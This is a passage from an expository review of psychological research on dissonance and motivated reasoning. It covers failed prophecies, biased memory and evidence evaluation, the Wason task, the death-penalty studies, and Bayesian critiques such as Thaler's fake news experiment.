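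They are less convincing about Love herself. She left out criticisms that two experts had sent her, and the Harmon-Joneses see this as the selective avoidance that dissonance theory predicts. But journalists leave out most of what people tell them, and nothing in the post shows whether Love was avoiding the criticisms or keeping to a word limit.

### Other prophecies

In the early 1960s Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group that had expected a nuclear attack. Of the 135 people who entered its shelters, 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They said God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an apathetic world. They had plenty of chances to win converts afterwards but didn't try. Kelly counts this as a failure of both of Festinger's predictions, but in Balch and colleagues' account the members kept their belief and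 only failed to recruit.

Balch and colleagues studied a group that fared worse when its prophecy failed. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Montana who led a small Baha'i sect, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. Roughly 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him, and others had run up large debts building shelters. The researchers took part with Jensen's permission, sat in three of the shelters and later interviewed 41 of his followers. They judged that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions.

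When 5:55 passed in the shared shelter, people went on with their jobs, and some slipped away. At about half past eight a large group went out to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen soon set a new date, 7 May. The members did not become more convinced or recruit more. Some admitted only several months later how shaken they had been. Balch and colleagues think the difference lay in social circumstances. Jensen's followers sat in scattered shelters with no shared explanation, while Martin's were together in one house when she gave them an explanation. If this is right, the fifth condition needs to be more exact, since the sect had close ties but its members couldn't easily talk to each other when the prediction failed.

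Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times, also count against Festinger. Joseph Zygmunt found in 1970 that failed predictions reduced recruiting, and Richard Singelenberg found the same in a 1989 study of Dutch Witnesses after a prophecy for 1975. The Witnesses survived, though, as did the churches that grew out of Miller's movement.

Melton thinks that religious groups normally survive failed predictions, and that testing times usually strengthen them. But surviving groups are easier to find. Suppose 100 groups make failed predictions and 80 of them collapse. If scholars hear about nine in ten of the survivors but only one in ten of the groups that collapsed, they will know of 18 survivors and 8 collapses, and conclude that 69% survive when only 20% do.

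Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) that this bias is present throughout the literature, and that even in the published cases the most common outcome is that the group ends. He reports that of five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many of its members and one cannot be traced. Groups that based their predictions on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations, which fits the contrast between the Witnesses and Martin.

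After a belief fails, a group's average conviction can rise if the doubters leave, even if no member has become more convinced. Studies of hazing have the same selection problem, and researchers can avoid it only by following individuals, including those who leave.

It can also be unclear whether believers see the prophecy as refuted. Religion Watch's *Charismatic prophets show few signs of recanting after failed prophecies* (2021) reports on church leaders who had prophesied that Donald Trump would win re-election in 2020. Any of them who thought he had really won would see nothing to recant, so their case may not meet the fourth condition.

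### Experiments on believers

Experimenters can at least choose who sees the contrary evidence. In 1975 C. Daniel Batson gave young Christians an article claiming that the death and resurrection of Jesus were a hoax. The believers who accepted the article as true afterwards expressed a stronger belief in his divinity. This is harder to defend as rational than Martin's case. People with different prior beliefs can reasonably disagree about what evidence shows, but no prior belief justifies believing a claim more after accepting evidence against it.

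The main weakness is that Batson could assign the article but could not control who believed it. Those who believed it may have differed from those who didn't, for example by agreeing more readily with whatever they had just read. Participants may also have reported stronger faith to show loyalty under attack, without any change in their private beliefs. The Harmon-Joneses rely on this study as their example of beliefs growing stronger in a controlled setting, but a single experiment from 1975 is limited evidence to weigh against the field studies.

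People can also protect a belief without strengthening it. In 1997 Christopher Burris, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Ryan Tarpley had people who believed in a good and powerful God read a news story about a tragedy that struck believers while they were praying for safety. The readers reconciled the story with their faith by turning to a broader belief, that God works in mysterious ways. The smoker who compares cigarettes with car accidents does something similar.

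In a 2020 experiment, the Harmon-Joneses and Thomas Denson had people read about either the sexual misconduct accusations against Trump or the history of space exploration. Among those who read about the accusations, strong Trump supporters who believed the article were the most likely to say they would share a meme mocking Hillary Clinton.

### Letting people answer in their own words

Harmon-Jones, Willardt and colleagues (2026), in *Responses to Belief-Conflicting Information*, asked Trump supporters to explain in their own words how they justified their support, whereas each of the experiments above looked for one kind of response. Two surveys in 2019 asked about the accusations of sexual misconduct. A third, in October 2022, asked about illegal activities connected with the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol. Raters sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall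 into several.

| Justification | October 2019 (113 people) | December 2019 (164 people) | October 2022 (184 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accusations are false | 52.2% | 48.2% | 61.4% |
| Others do the same | 31.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| His policies matter, not his personal life | 29.2% | 29.3% | 9.8% |
| I don't care about it | – | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| I no longer support him | – | – | 13.0% |

Measuring only disbelief would have missed about half of the justifications in 2019. An experiment that offers people only one way to reduce dissonance can mislead in two ways. People who would normally have shrugged the matter off may choose the option because it is there, which makes that response look more common than it is. People who have already shrugged it off may seem unaffected. Two earlier studies, from 1974 and 1995, found that people given two ways to reduce dissonance used whichever came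 first more than the other. An experiment with one option may therefore show that people can respond in that way, but it provides little evidence of what they do when nobody offers them options.

Harmon-Jones and colleagues suggest that people who gave the "policies" answers were using a method Festinger never listed, making two cognitions irrelevant to each other. One supporter wrote that they hadn't voted for Trump "to be my best friend". Harmon-Jones and colleagues also noticed that some people denied the accusations while adding that all politicians do such things. They take this as a sign that these people half believed the accusations. These people could equally have been arguing in an ordinary way, that he didn't do it and that, even if he did, he is no worse than other politicians.

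Whether these answers reduced any dissonance is much less certain. People were asked for a justification, so they would have given one whether or not they felt uncomfortable. Someone who said that only policies matter may have thought so before voting for Trump, and someone who distrusts the media may have doubted the accusations from the start. In the first survey, half of the experiment's participants had just read about the accusations and the other half about space exploration, and this made no difference to their answers.

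The third survey did measure discomfort, and supporters who felt more bothered by the article about the Capitol attack were more likely to call the accusations false (a correlation of 0.29). Harmon-Jones and colleagues see this as evidence that discomfort leads to disbelief. But the disbelief could come first, since people who think an article is a smear will also be bothered by it. The survey question added to this problem by mixing disagreement with distress, because its lowest answer was that the article had not contradicted the person's beliefs.

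The samples were not representative of American voters, and the researchers assumed, without asking, that supporters would regard the alleged acts as wrong. The researchers also had no answers from before the accusations. Asking the same supporters for their reasons before and after a scandal breaks would show which justifications are new.

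## How a wish affects memory search, scrutiny and the decision to stop

The Trump supporters in those surveys gave reasons because researchers asked for them. Kunda thought that even when nobody asks, people accept the conclusion they want only if they can make a case for it that would satisfy a neutral observer. They build the case from the memories, beliefs and rules of inference that come to mind, and their wish affects which ones do. They don't notice this, so they think they have been objective, although with the opposite wish they might have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

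A 1989 experiment by Kunda and William Klein shows both the bias and its limit. Participants expected to play a history quiz and saw a man answer every sample question correctly. Those who expected him to be their partner rated his knowledge of history higher than those who expected to play against him. But even his future opponents rated him above average, since a perfect score was hard to overlook. They made it less impressive by rating the average student as better at such questions, and luck as more important, than his future partners did.

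People may not change their view if they have no information to support the one they want. In a 1988 study by Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida, White men who expected to date a White woman liked her no more than men who expected only a brief meeting. The men knew little about her except details such as her favourite foods and colours. Participants in Berscheid's dating study did come to like their future date more, but they had watched that person take part in a discussion. Kunda thought this difference in information explained the different results.

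Limits like these are only indirect evidence of how people reason. For example, students who argue against their own view usually stay on their original side, but they might be compromising between wanting to change their opinion and wanting to keep it. Researchers have tested more directly what people remember, which rules they apply and when they stop looking.

### Searching memory

In 1990 Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong had students read that either extraverts or introverts do better in their studies and careers. The students then listed events from their own lives that showed how outgoing or shy they were. Those who had read that introverts succeed listed more introverted memories, and were more likely to list one first. In another experiment, students were faster to recall memories that fitted the successful trait. A third experiment used people who were already clearly extraverted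 or introverted. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted after reading that extraverts succeed, but the extraverts always rated themselves far more extraverted than the introverts did.

The students might have been trying to make a good impression rather than remembering selectively. But that explanation fits the faster responses less well, because people can't easily control how quickly a memory comes to them. Sanitioso and colleagues also had some students read that a trait helps police officers, a career few of them wanted. These students agreed the trait was desirable but did not claim to have more of it.

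In *Implicit and explicit Motivated Self-Perception as hypothesis-driven self-construal*, Kaufmann, Sojo and colleagues repeated the memory experiment with 127 psychology students in Australia. The students read a short made-up report that either introverts or extraverts were better paid. Of the memories listed by students who read that introverts were better paid, 39% were introverted, against 24% in the other group (an effect size of 0.50). Chance would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time. The two groups' ratings of their own personality differed by only 0.6 points on a 10-point scale, which chance would produce about 7% of the time. The replication therefore supports the bias in memory better than the change in self-image that the bias is supposed to cause. Because nobody read a neutral report, it is unclear which group's memories had shifted.

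A wish may also affect how general a memory is. Brunot and Sanitioso (2004), in *Motivational influence on the quality of memories*, used the same kind of experiment and found that people recalled memories of the desired trait in more general terms. A general memory, such as "I used to go to a lot of parties", is better evidence of an outgoing character than a memory of one party.

Kunda suggested that a wish might only determine which question people ask themselves. When people test an idea, they tend to look for cases that fit it, even if they don't care about the answer. In a 1979 experiment, Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor had people read about a woman and judge several days later whether she would suit a particular job. People recalled more of her extraverted behaviour if the job needed an extravert, and more of her introverted behaviour if it needed an introvert. Similarly, someone who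 wants to be extraverted may ask "Am I extraverted?" and get a biased answer through this same tendency. Kunda could not tell whether a wish does more than this, for example by making people keep asking new questions until they get an answer they like.

A wish probably has only a small effect on memory. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, cite a 1999 meta-analysis which found that people had slightly better memory for information that suited them, though results varied a lot between studies. They point out that a wish could either weaken or strengthen memory for unwelcome information. Someone who likes a politician may want to forget a scandal, or may remember it well in order to have an answer ready. If both results count as motivated, memory experiments can't do much to test whether wishes affect memory.

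### Choosing a rule

People can also be selective about how they reason from the facts. In a well-known puzzle, a cab hits someone and drives off, and a witness says it was green. In the city, 15% of cabs are green, and the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the cab was green are 15:85 multiplied by 4, or a probability of 41%. Most people ignore how rare green cabs are and give a much higher figure.

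In 1987 Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope asked some participants to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer. These participants did take the proportion of green cabs into account, and gave much lower estimates when few cabs were green. They seem to have thought of using the proportion because it helped their client. But the design could not rule out that the role simply made them think harder, in which case they would also have used the proportion when it hurt the client. They were also only playing a part, and may not have wanted the cab to be any particular colour.

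Sanitioso and Kunda tested how a wish to avoid work affects judgment. Participants had to decide how many athletic competitions to watch in order to predict the athletes' final rankings. Some expected watching to take a lot of effort, and others expected it to be easy. Only those who expected a lot of effort thought that several competitions would be a much better guide than one. This belief suits somebody who wants to watch less, because if each extra competition improves the prediction a lot, a few are enough. Here too, the people facing more effort may just have thought about the problem more carefully.

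A wish sometimes leads people to use a better rule for reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which people who had read that rational thinking leads to success came to see themselves as more rational. They then spent longer on reasoning problems, made more use of base rates, such as the proportion of green cabs in a problem about taxis, and got more answers right.

### Looking harder at bad news

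In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and watched to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed colour. Those hoping for green watched it much longer before accepting the result. People with an unwelcome result were also more likely to repeat the test, thought of more unusual things in their recent lives that might have affected it, and rated it less accurate. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert describes the experiment in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

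In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence from cards with unflattering information about him, turning them over one at a time until they had made up their minds. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept going.

The students' behaviour in the saliva study could be reasonable, because young people have good grounds for thinking they are healthy. If one student in a hundred has the deficiency, and the test catches every real case but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a student with a bad result has only about a 9% chance of being ill. She has good reason to check it, whatever she hopes, while a student with a good result can rely on it because the test misses no real cases.

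*Motivated Thinking*, by Molden and Higgins, describes a later experiment by Ditto and others that dealt with part of this objection. All the participants were told that they had tested positive for an invented enzyme. Half were told that it was good for their health and half that it was bad. Some heard that the test gave false positives 10% of the time, and others 0.05% of the time. People given bad news were dismissive of the less reliable test and found the more reliable one only somewhat more convincing. But if one person in a hundred has the enzyme, a positive result from the better test means a 95% chance of having it, so they should have found that test much more convincing. People given good news found both tests highly convincing, which would make sense only if they thought the enzyme was common enough for a 10% error rate not to matter.

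Ditto and his colleagues also found that people criticised unwelcome results much less when they were distracted, which suggests that the extra doubt takes effort. In *Motivated Reasoning* (2000), the experimenters got people to favour a brand, and those people then thought more carefully about a message that went against their preference. Earlier differences in liking for the brand can't explain this, but whatever made people like it may also have given them reasons to doubt the message.

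### Stopping when the answer is good enough

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this difference in 1991 by saying that people ask "Can I believe this?" when they want a claim to be true and "Must I believe this?" when they don't. Almost any claim has something in its favour, so people asking the first question soon find what they need and stop. Those asking the second usually find a reason to keep looking, because almost any evidence has some flaw.

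Stopping sooner when the evidence is welcome can bias a conclusion even if a person interprets each piece of evidence fairly. Suppose a smoker thinks her lungs are equally likely to be healthy or diseased, and takes a series of independent tests, each of which is right two times in three. She concludes that she is healthy as soon as good results outnumber bad ones by one, but accepts that she is ill only when bad results outnumber good ones by three.

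| | Concludes she is healthy if she is healthy | Concludes she is healthy if she is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at one good result ahead or three bad results ahead | 93% | 47% |
| Stops at two ahead either way | 80% | 20% |

If she is ill, the first test still comes back good a third of the time, and she stops there. Among smokers who used her rule, 70% would decide they were healthy, though only 50% are.

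She has judged each result correctly but settled the question too soon. With one more good result than bad, she is twice as likely to be healthy as ill, which means a 67% probability that she is healthy. If she kept that figure in mind and went on having tests, she would be reasoning well.

Unequal standards of proof can be reasonable. A criminal court needs stronger proof than a civil court because convicting an innocent person is especially bad. But for the smoker, missing a disease is more dangerous than having another test, so a doctor whose only goal was accuracy would want more evidence before sending her home than before ordering a scan.

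People do not always search in a biased way, though. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of people choosing products. Before choosing, participants showed no tendency to look for information that supported the product they were leaning towards, whether the products were cheap or expensive. This fits Festinger's expectation that people look at information fairly impartially until they have committed themselves. But the studies tested which information people looked for, and someone who asks for information on both sides can still stop when she likes the answer.

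### Testing a rule

Unwelcome claims can make people reason better. The evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up are E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it. About 20% of people get this right. Most of the others choose the 4, which could fit the rule, and leave out the 7.

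In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), Dawson, Gilovich and Regan gave people a rule they would want to be false. In the first of two experiments, 44 Cornell students answered 24 questions about how strong and changeable their emotions were. Nearly everyone gives mostly high or mostly low answers, so each student could easily see which type they were. They then learned that scientists were studying a sample of monks and rabbis to see whether everyone of one emotional type had died early. Four cards stood for four of these men, and the sides facing up read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". The students had to choose the two cards that would test the rule.

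Of the 24 students whose own type was supposed to die early, 11 (46%) chose correctly, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%). Nearly everyone in both groups turned over the card for the type named in the rule, so the difference came from whether they also turned over the "late death" card.

In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes, such as the claim that all women are bad drivers, and could choose as many cards as they liked. The table shows how many students in each group chose correctly.

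| | Stereotype about the student's own group | Stereotype about another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% of 31 | 16% of 25 |
| Positive | 14% of 14 | 20% of 10 |

These differences are large, but the samples are small. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 60 percentage points.

The students may have done better because they doubted the rule, whether or not they wanted it to be false. Dawson and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people did better on rules they suspected were false but had no personal stake in. A woman who drives well knows that not all women are bad drivers, so she may think of looking for exceptions. She presumably also knows of exceptions to flattering claims about women, and knowing such exceptions didn't seem to help students test the positive stereotypes. But only 14 students tested a positive stereotype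 about their own group, and two of them got it right. The first experiment is harder to explain by doubt, since nobody knew when they would die, although most young people do expect to live a long time.

Looking for exceptions is the right way to test a rule that allows none. Dawson and colleagues did not think the students had become better at logic, or expect them to do better afterwards on a version with letters and numbers. In other experiments, they found that people who didn't want to believe a claim accepted it when the evidence was strong.

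### Wanting to be right

Paying people for the right answer does not help much with Wason's cards, because people who want to solve the puzzle still don't think of looking for exceptions. Wanting to be accurate does help when the problem is haste. In 1983 Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found that people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes when they expected to have to justify their judgements or thought the judgements would affect someone's life. Time pressure made these biases worse.

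Tetlock's murder-trial experiment had suggested that having to justify their views does more than make people cautious. In 1985 he tested this more directly, using people's tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation. Participants who expected to have to defend their views drew weaker conclusions about the character of someone who had little choice about what he did, but not about someone who had chosen freely. General caution would have weakened their conclusions about both. In 1987 Tetlock and Jae Il Kim had people study someone's answers to a personality test and predict that person's answers to other questions. Those who expected to have to justify their predictions considered more possibilities, predicted more accurately and were less overconfident.

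Kunda suspected that an accuracy goal could make the bias worse when people also have a wish. Someone with a lot to lose if a cherished belief is wrong may think harder about how to defend it, and so find better arguments. Many psychologists assumed that an accuracy goal would reduce the bias, and in 1990 nobody had seriously tested the two views against each other.

In experiments on persuasion, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for policies they disliked, and told only some of them that the policy would affect them. The students who expected to be affected were more persuaded by strong arguments than the others were, and less persuaded by weak ones, as if they cared only about what was true. Kunda argued that people can distinguish good arguments from bad ones and still give the good ones too little credit. Testing this would require showing the same argument to people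 who wanted opposite conclusions to be true.

More recent evidence is mixed. Hutmacher and colleagues report that paying people for accurate answers and prompting them to think about accuracy both reduce motivated reasoning somewhat. Some studies also find less of it among people with better scientific reasoning, but others find that such people use their skills to defend what they already think. General reasoning ability may matter less than whether people look for evidence against their own view.

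Experiments that ask people to consider the opposite view support this. In 1980 Asher Koriat and colleagues found that people became less confident in their answers to general knowledge questions when they gave reasons against those answers. Giving reasons in favour did not change their confidence, presumably because they had already thought of those reasons. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues found that people judged research they disagreed with more fairly when asked how they would have judged it if it had come out the other way, but not when told to be objective.

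### Whether the self must be involved

Most of these experiments put something personal at stake, such as people's health, their character or the reputation of their group. Some psychologists think motivated reasoning requires a personal stake. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy. She may doubt this because she enjoys coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself. On the second view, people's reasoning should be more biased when a belief is more central to their identity.

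Sanitioso and Kunda's participants seem to be a counterexample, since wanting to watch fewer competitions has little to do with identity. Researchers have also found similar biases in simple learning tasks that use abstract material with no personal meaning, but they don't know whether the same brain process is responsible.

Psychologists also haven't established how much of the bias comes from thinking differently about unwelcome evidence and how much from thinking about it more. The cab and competition experiments suggest that people choose a different rule, while Ditto and Lopez's suggest that they keep looking longer. Hutmacher and colleagues think both may happen and that researchers need better methods to separate them. They consider motivated reasoning in general a robust finding because it has appeared repeatedly across topics and designs, but they would like more systematic replications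 of the core experiments.

If an experimenter showed everyone the same evidence for the same length of time and they still leaned towards the conclusion they wanted, stopping early could not be the only cause of the bias.

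## Whether one-sided judgements of evidence show a motive

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies of whether it deters murder. Each side thought better of the study it agreed with, and both said that reading the two had strengthened their views. This became one of the best-known results in research on motivated reasoning. But a reader who already believed one side would also rate the studies unequally, even without caring which side was right. Researchers have therefore looked for experiments that separate the effect of wanting a conclusion to be true from the effect of already believing it.

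### The death penalty studies

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 strong supporters and 24 strong opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither side always had the better method.

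For each study, the students first saw only the result and said how far it had changed their views. They then read about the method and what critics had said about it, rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and again said how far their views had changed. The scales ran from −8 to +8.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people, using updated versions of the materials. The table shows how well participants thought each study was done.

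| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The 2014 ratings are higher throughout, but each side again preferred the study it agreed with, by a margin at least as large as in 1979.

The students in 1979 also reported that, after reading everything, their views had hardened, with supporters moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it. When they had seen only a study's result, however, both sides reported moving towards that result, whichever it was. Once supporters had read the details and criticisms, they said that the study finding no deterrence had made them more favourable to the death penalty, by almost as much as the other study had (0.7 points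 compared with 0.8). Opponents reported the reverse. People apparently took an unwelcome study as support for their own view only after they had been able to examine it.

### Saying that one's view has hardened

People who say their view has hardened may be wrong, because they have to remember what they used to think. The students in Bem and McConnell's 1970 experiment tended to remember their old opinion as the same as their new one. People may also be answering a different question, such as how sure they feel now or what they thought of the evidence.

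Some later researchers therefore asked people for their views before and after reading, and calculated the change themselves. In a study by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), people reported that their views on capital punishment had hardened, and those with extreme views generally reported more hardening. But according to Guess and Coppock, no repeat of the experiment that measured change directly has found hardening. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that some people, but not many, do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. They distinguished these people from those who move from neutral to a moderate opinion, who may just be working out what they think.

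Guess and Coppock's main criticism of the 1979 experiment is that it had no control group, since everyone read both studies. They randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and found that supporters and opponents alike moved in the direction of the evidence they received. This was true whether people reported their own change or the researchers calculated it. But when they used the 1979 method and analysed only the 118 people who had read one study each way, supporters again reported moving 2.6 points one way and opponents 3.1 points the other. The original result is easy to reproduce, but it is poor evidence that reading mixed evidence moves people's views further apart.

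### How a neutral reader can rate the studies unequally

The unequal ratings are much more reliable than the hardening, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters murder, but has no wish for this to be true or false. She also thinks that half of all studies of the question are good and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss.

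By her reckoning, a good study will report deterrence 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a poor one 50% of the time. When she reads a report of deterrence, the probability that the study is good rises from 0.50 to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or 0.60. After a report of no deterrence, it falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or 0.34. For an opponent who thinks deterrence only 20% likely, these two probabilities are reversed. Both have reasoned correctly, and each rates a study more highly when its result matches what they already believed.

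Neither side should end up more convinced. A study of unknown quality gets the right answer 70% of the time, so a report of deterrence multiplies the supporter's odds by 7/3, and the opposite report multiplies them by 3/7. After one of each, she is back at 80%. This model explains why people rate the studies unequally, but not why their views harden.

Her opinion would harden if, having given the agreeable study a 0.60 chance of being good and the other a 0.34 chance, she went back and weighed each result by those figures. That would take her from 80% to about 87%. It would be a mistake, because she would be using her opinion twice, first to judge the studies and then, through those judgements, to support that same opinion. Lord and colleagues thought their students' real error was this kind of double use, though they accepted that people may reasonably judge a study partly by whether its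 result is plausible. People could make the same error on a question they didn't care about, so it doesn't by itself show a motive.

Other readers might become more confident in their views without making any mistake. A supporter of the death penalty might believe that poor studies always report no deterrence, because the people who run them dislike the death penalty. To her, a report of deterrence can come only from a good study, so it counts for a lot, while a report of no deterrence counts for little because it could come from a poor one. Reading one of each would raise her confidence in deterrence from 80% to 95%. An opponent who suspects poor studies of the opposite slant would go from 20% to 5%. One can ask whether these suspicions are justified, but the ratings won't show whether either reader was influenced by what they wanted to believe.

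### An old dispute

Celniker (2022) recounts in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* that psychologists were having this argument by the 1970s. People tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances, which looks like vanity. Dale Miller and Michael Ross pointed out in 1975 that people usually expect to succeed, and may treat unexpected results differently from expected ones regardless of what they want. In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that experiments had not distinguished between the two explanations, much as Greenwald had argued about dissonance and self-perception.

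In 2020 Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this argument more precisely about experiments on politics. In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same study, but researchers randomly assign whether the reported result suits the reader's side. This varies not only whether readers want the result to be true, but also everything else that makes it more or less believable to them. An unwelcome result is usually also surprising, so people could rate it lower for either reason.

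Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, similarly think that the findings on why Americans disagree about global warming fit motivated reasoning no better than they fit people who want to be accurate but differ in which evidence they find credible. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) extends this defence to people who trust their own party's sources more. Someone who shares my values is less likely to want to deceive me, and will probably favour policies that serve those values, so I may trust her because I want to be right.

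One response is to work out what an unbiased person would believe after seeing the evidence and compare that with what people do believe. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020) and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the Bayesian answer. But this calculation has to take people's priors as given. If a man has spent twenty years believing whatever suited his party, his prior already contains the bias, even if he now updates correctly on new evidence.

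### Messages that tell a neutral reader nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) made people's priors irrelevant by giving them messages that, by their own estimates, were as likely to be false as true.

In one question, Thaler told people that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler expected Republicans to want a high answer and Democrats a low one. He asked people for a number that they thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below, so a Republican who guessed 60 thought there was a 50% chance that the true figure was above 60.

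She then gets a message such as "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 60." A computer picks at random whether it comes from True News, which always tells the truth, or Fake News, which always lies. She has to say how likely it is that the message came from True News. She thinks there is a one-half probability that the answer is above 60, so she should expect each source to send this message half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she has learned nothing about the source.

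If Thaler had instead compared the answer with a fixed number, participants' prior beliefs would have mattered. Someone who is 90% sure that the answer is above 50 has good reason to be 90% sure that a message saying so comes from True News.

Thaler describes a person with a wish as adding one more factor to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × pull of the wish

For a person with no wish for either answer to be true, the pull is 1. In most experiments the pull is hard to separate from the likelihood ratio. Here the likelihood ratio is 1, so a consistent difference in how people judge welcome and unwelcome messages points to the pull.

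Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 with about 1,000 Americans, who had a better chance of a $10 bonus if their answers were accurate. It covered nine political topics, including gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. The main analysis used the 897 people who preferred one party to the other. They gave messages that suited their party about a 62% chance of coming from True News, and messages that suited the other party about 53%. The gap was 9.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6. It appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among people with stronger party preferences. Trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants also put more trust in messages that flattered their own performance in the experiment.

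This gap is small. In the formula, the pull is about 1.2 for a welcome message and 1/1.2 for an unwelcome one, much weaker than the mark on the smoker's scan, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. But it led people to trust false messages more than true ones, by 6 points on the political questions. Their guesses tended to be wrong in their party's direction, and the messages from Fake News then placed the answer even further in that direction. On the neutral questions, they did not trust Fake News more.

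Half of the participants could revise their guesses after the message, and they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. This tendency was about as strong as their stated trust in the messages would predict. A year later, Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants and predictions he had registered in advance, and again found the political bias.

The design depends on people's first guesses being what they really think. If people guess hastily and think harder when they see the message, their second thoughts may favour their party because they have heard more of its arguments. A Republican who guessed 60 might now remember several news stories about rising crime and decide that "greater" sounds right. She could be correcting a careless guess, without wanting the message to be true. Thaler found that people spent about as long on unwelcome messages as on welcome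 ones (14.8 seconds against 14.6), so they weren't thinking longer about good news. But they could still have spent that time recalling arguments that favoured their party.

Some people may also have taken "Fake News" to mean media hostile to their party, although the instructions defined it differently. They would then have had reason to suspect that an unwelcome message was fake. They should also have learned more from a welcome message than from an unwelcome one they trusted equally. Thaler saw no sign of this, though he says the data aren't precise enough to rule it out. Others may have given answers that favoured their party, whatever they believed. Thaler thinks they would have done so in their first guess and had no reason to shift their answer further after the message. This is plausible, but a message that brings up party politics could also make someone keener to favour their party.

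None of these explanations fits all the results well. Thaler's experiment is the best evidence in this dispute that people's wishes can affect how they judge information.

### Rating a study before knowing its result

Celniker borrowed the idea behind registered reports. In four experiments with 4,010 people, he had some people rate the methods of studies on political subjects before they knew the results, and compared their ratings with those of people who already knew. He and Peter Ditto, who ran the saliva-test experiments, present the work in *Of preferences and priors*.

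In the third experiment, 912 people read a version of Lord and colleagues' comparison of neighbouring states. They all learned that in eight of the ten pairs, the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate, but half rated the method before they knew this and half afterwards. They answered eight questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including whether ten pairs of states was an appropriate sample and how well a state's murder rate measures its violent crime. The table gives the average rating for people at three levels of prior belief that the death penalty works.

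| Prior belief that the death penalty deters crime | Rated before knowing the result | Rated after knowing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than average | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Stronger than average | 5.19 | 5.32 |

People who didn't know the result gave the method nearly the same rating whatever they believed about the death penalty, so the two sides don't have different tastes in research methods. Once they knew the result, sceptics rated the method more than a point lower, while believers rated it barely higher.

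However, the reader without a wish would do nearly the same. She gives the study a 0.50 chance of being good before she knows the result. Afterwards, that chance rises to 0.60 if she expected the result or falls to 0.34 if she didn't, and the fall is bigger than the rise. Jonathan Baron and John Jost argued in 2019 that people who are confident of a belief can reasonably think less of a study that contradicts it. If so, hiding the result leaves the reader's prior belief in place and only withholds the information she would apply it to.

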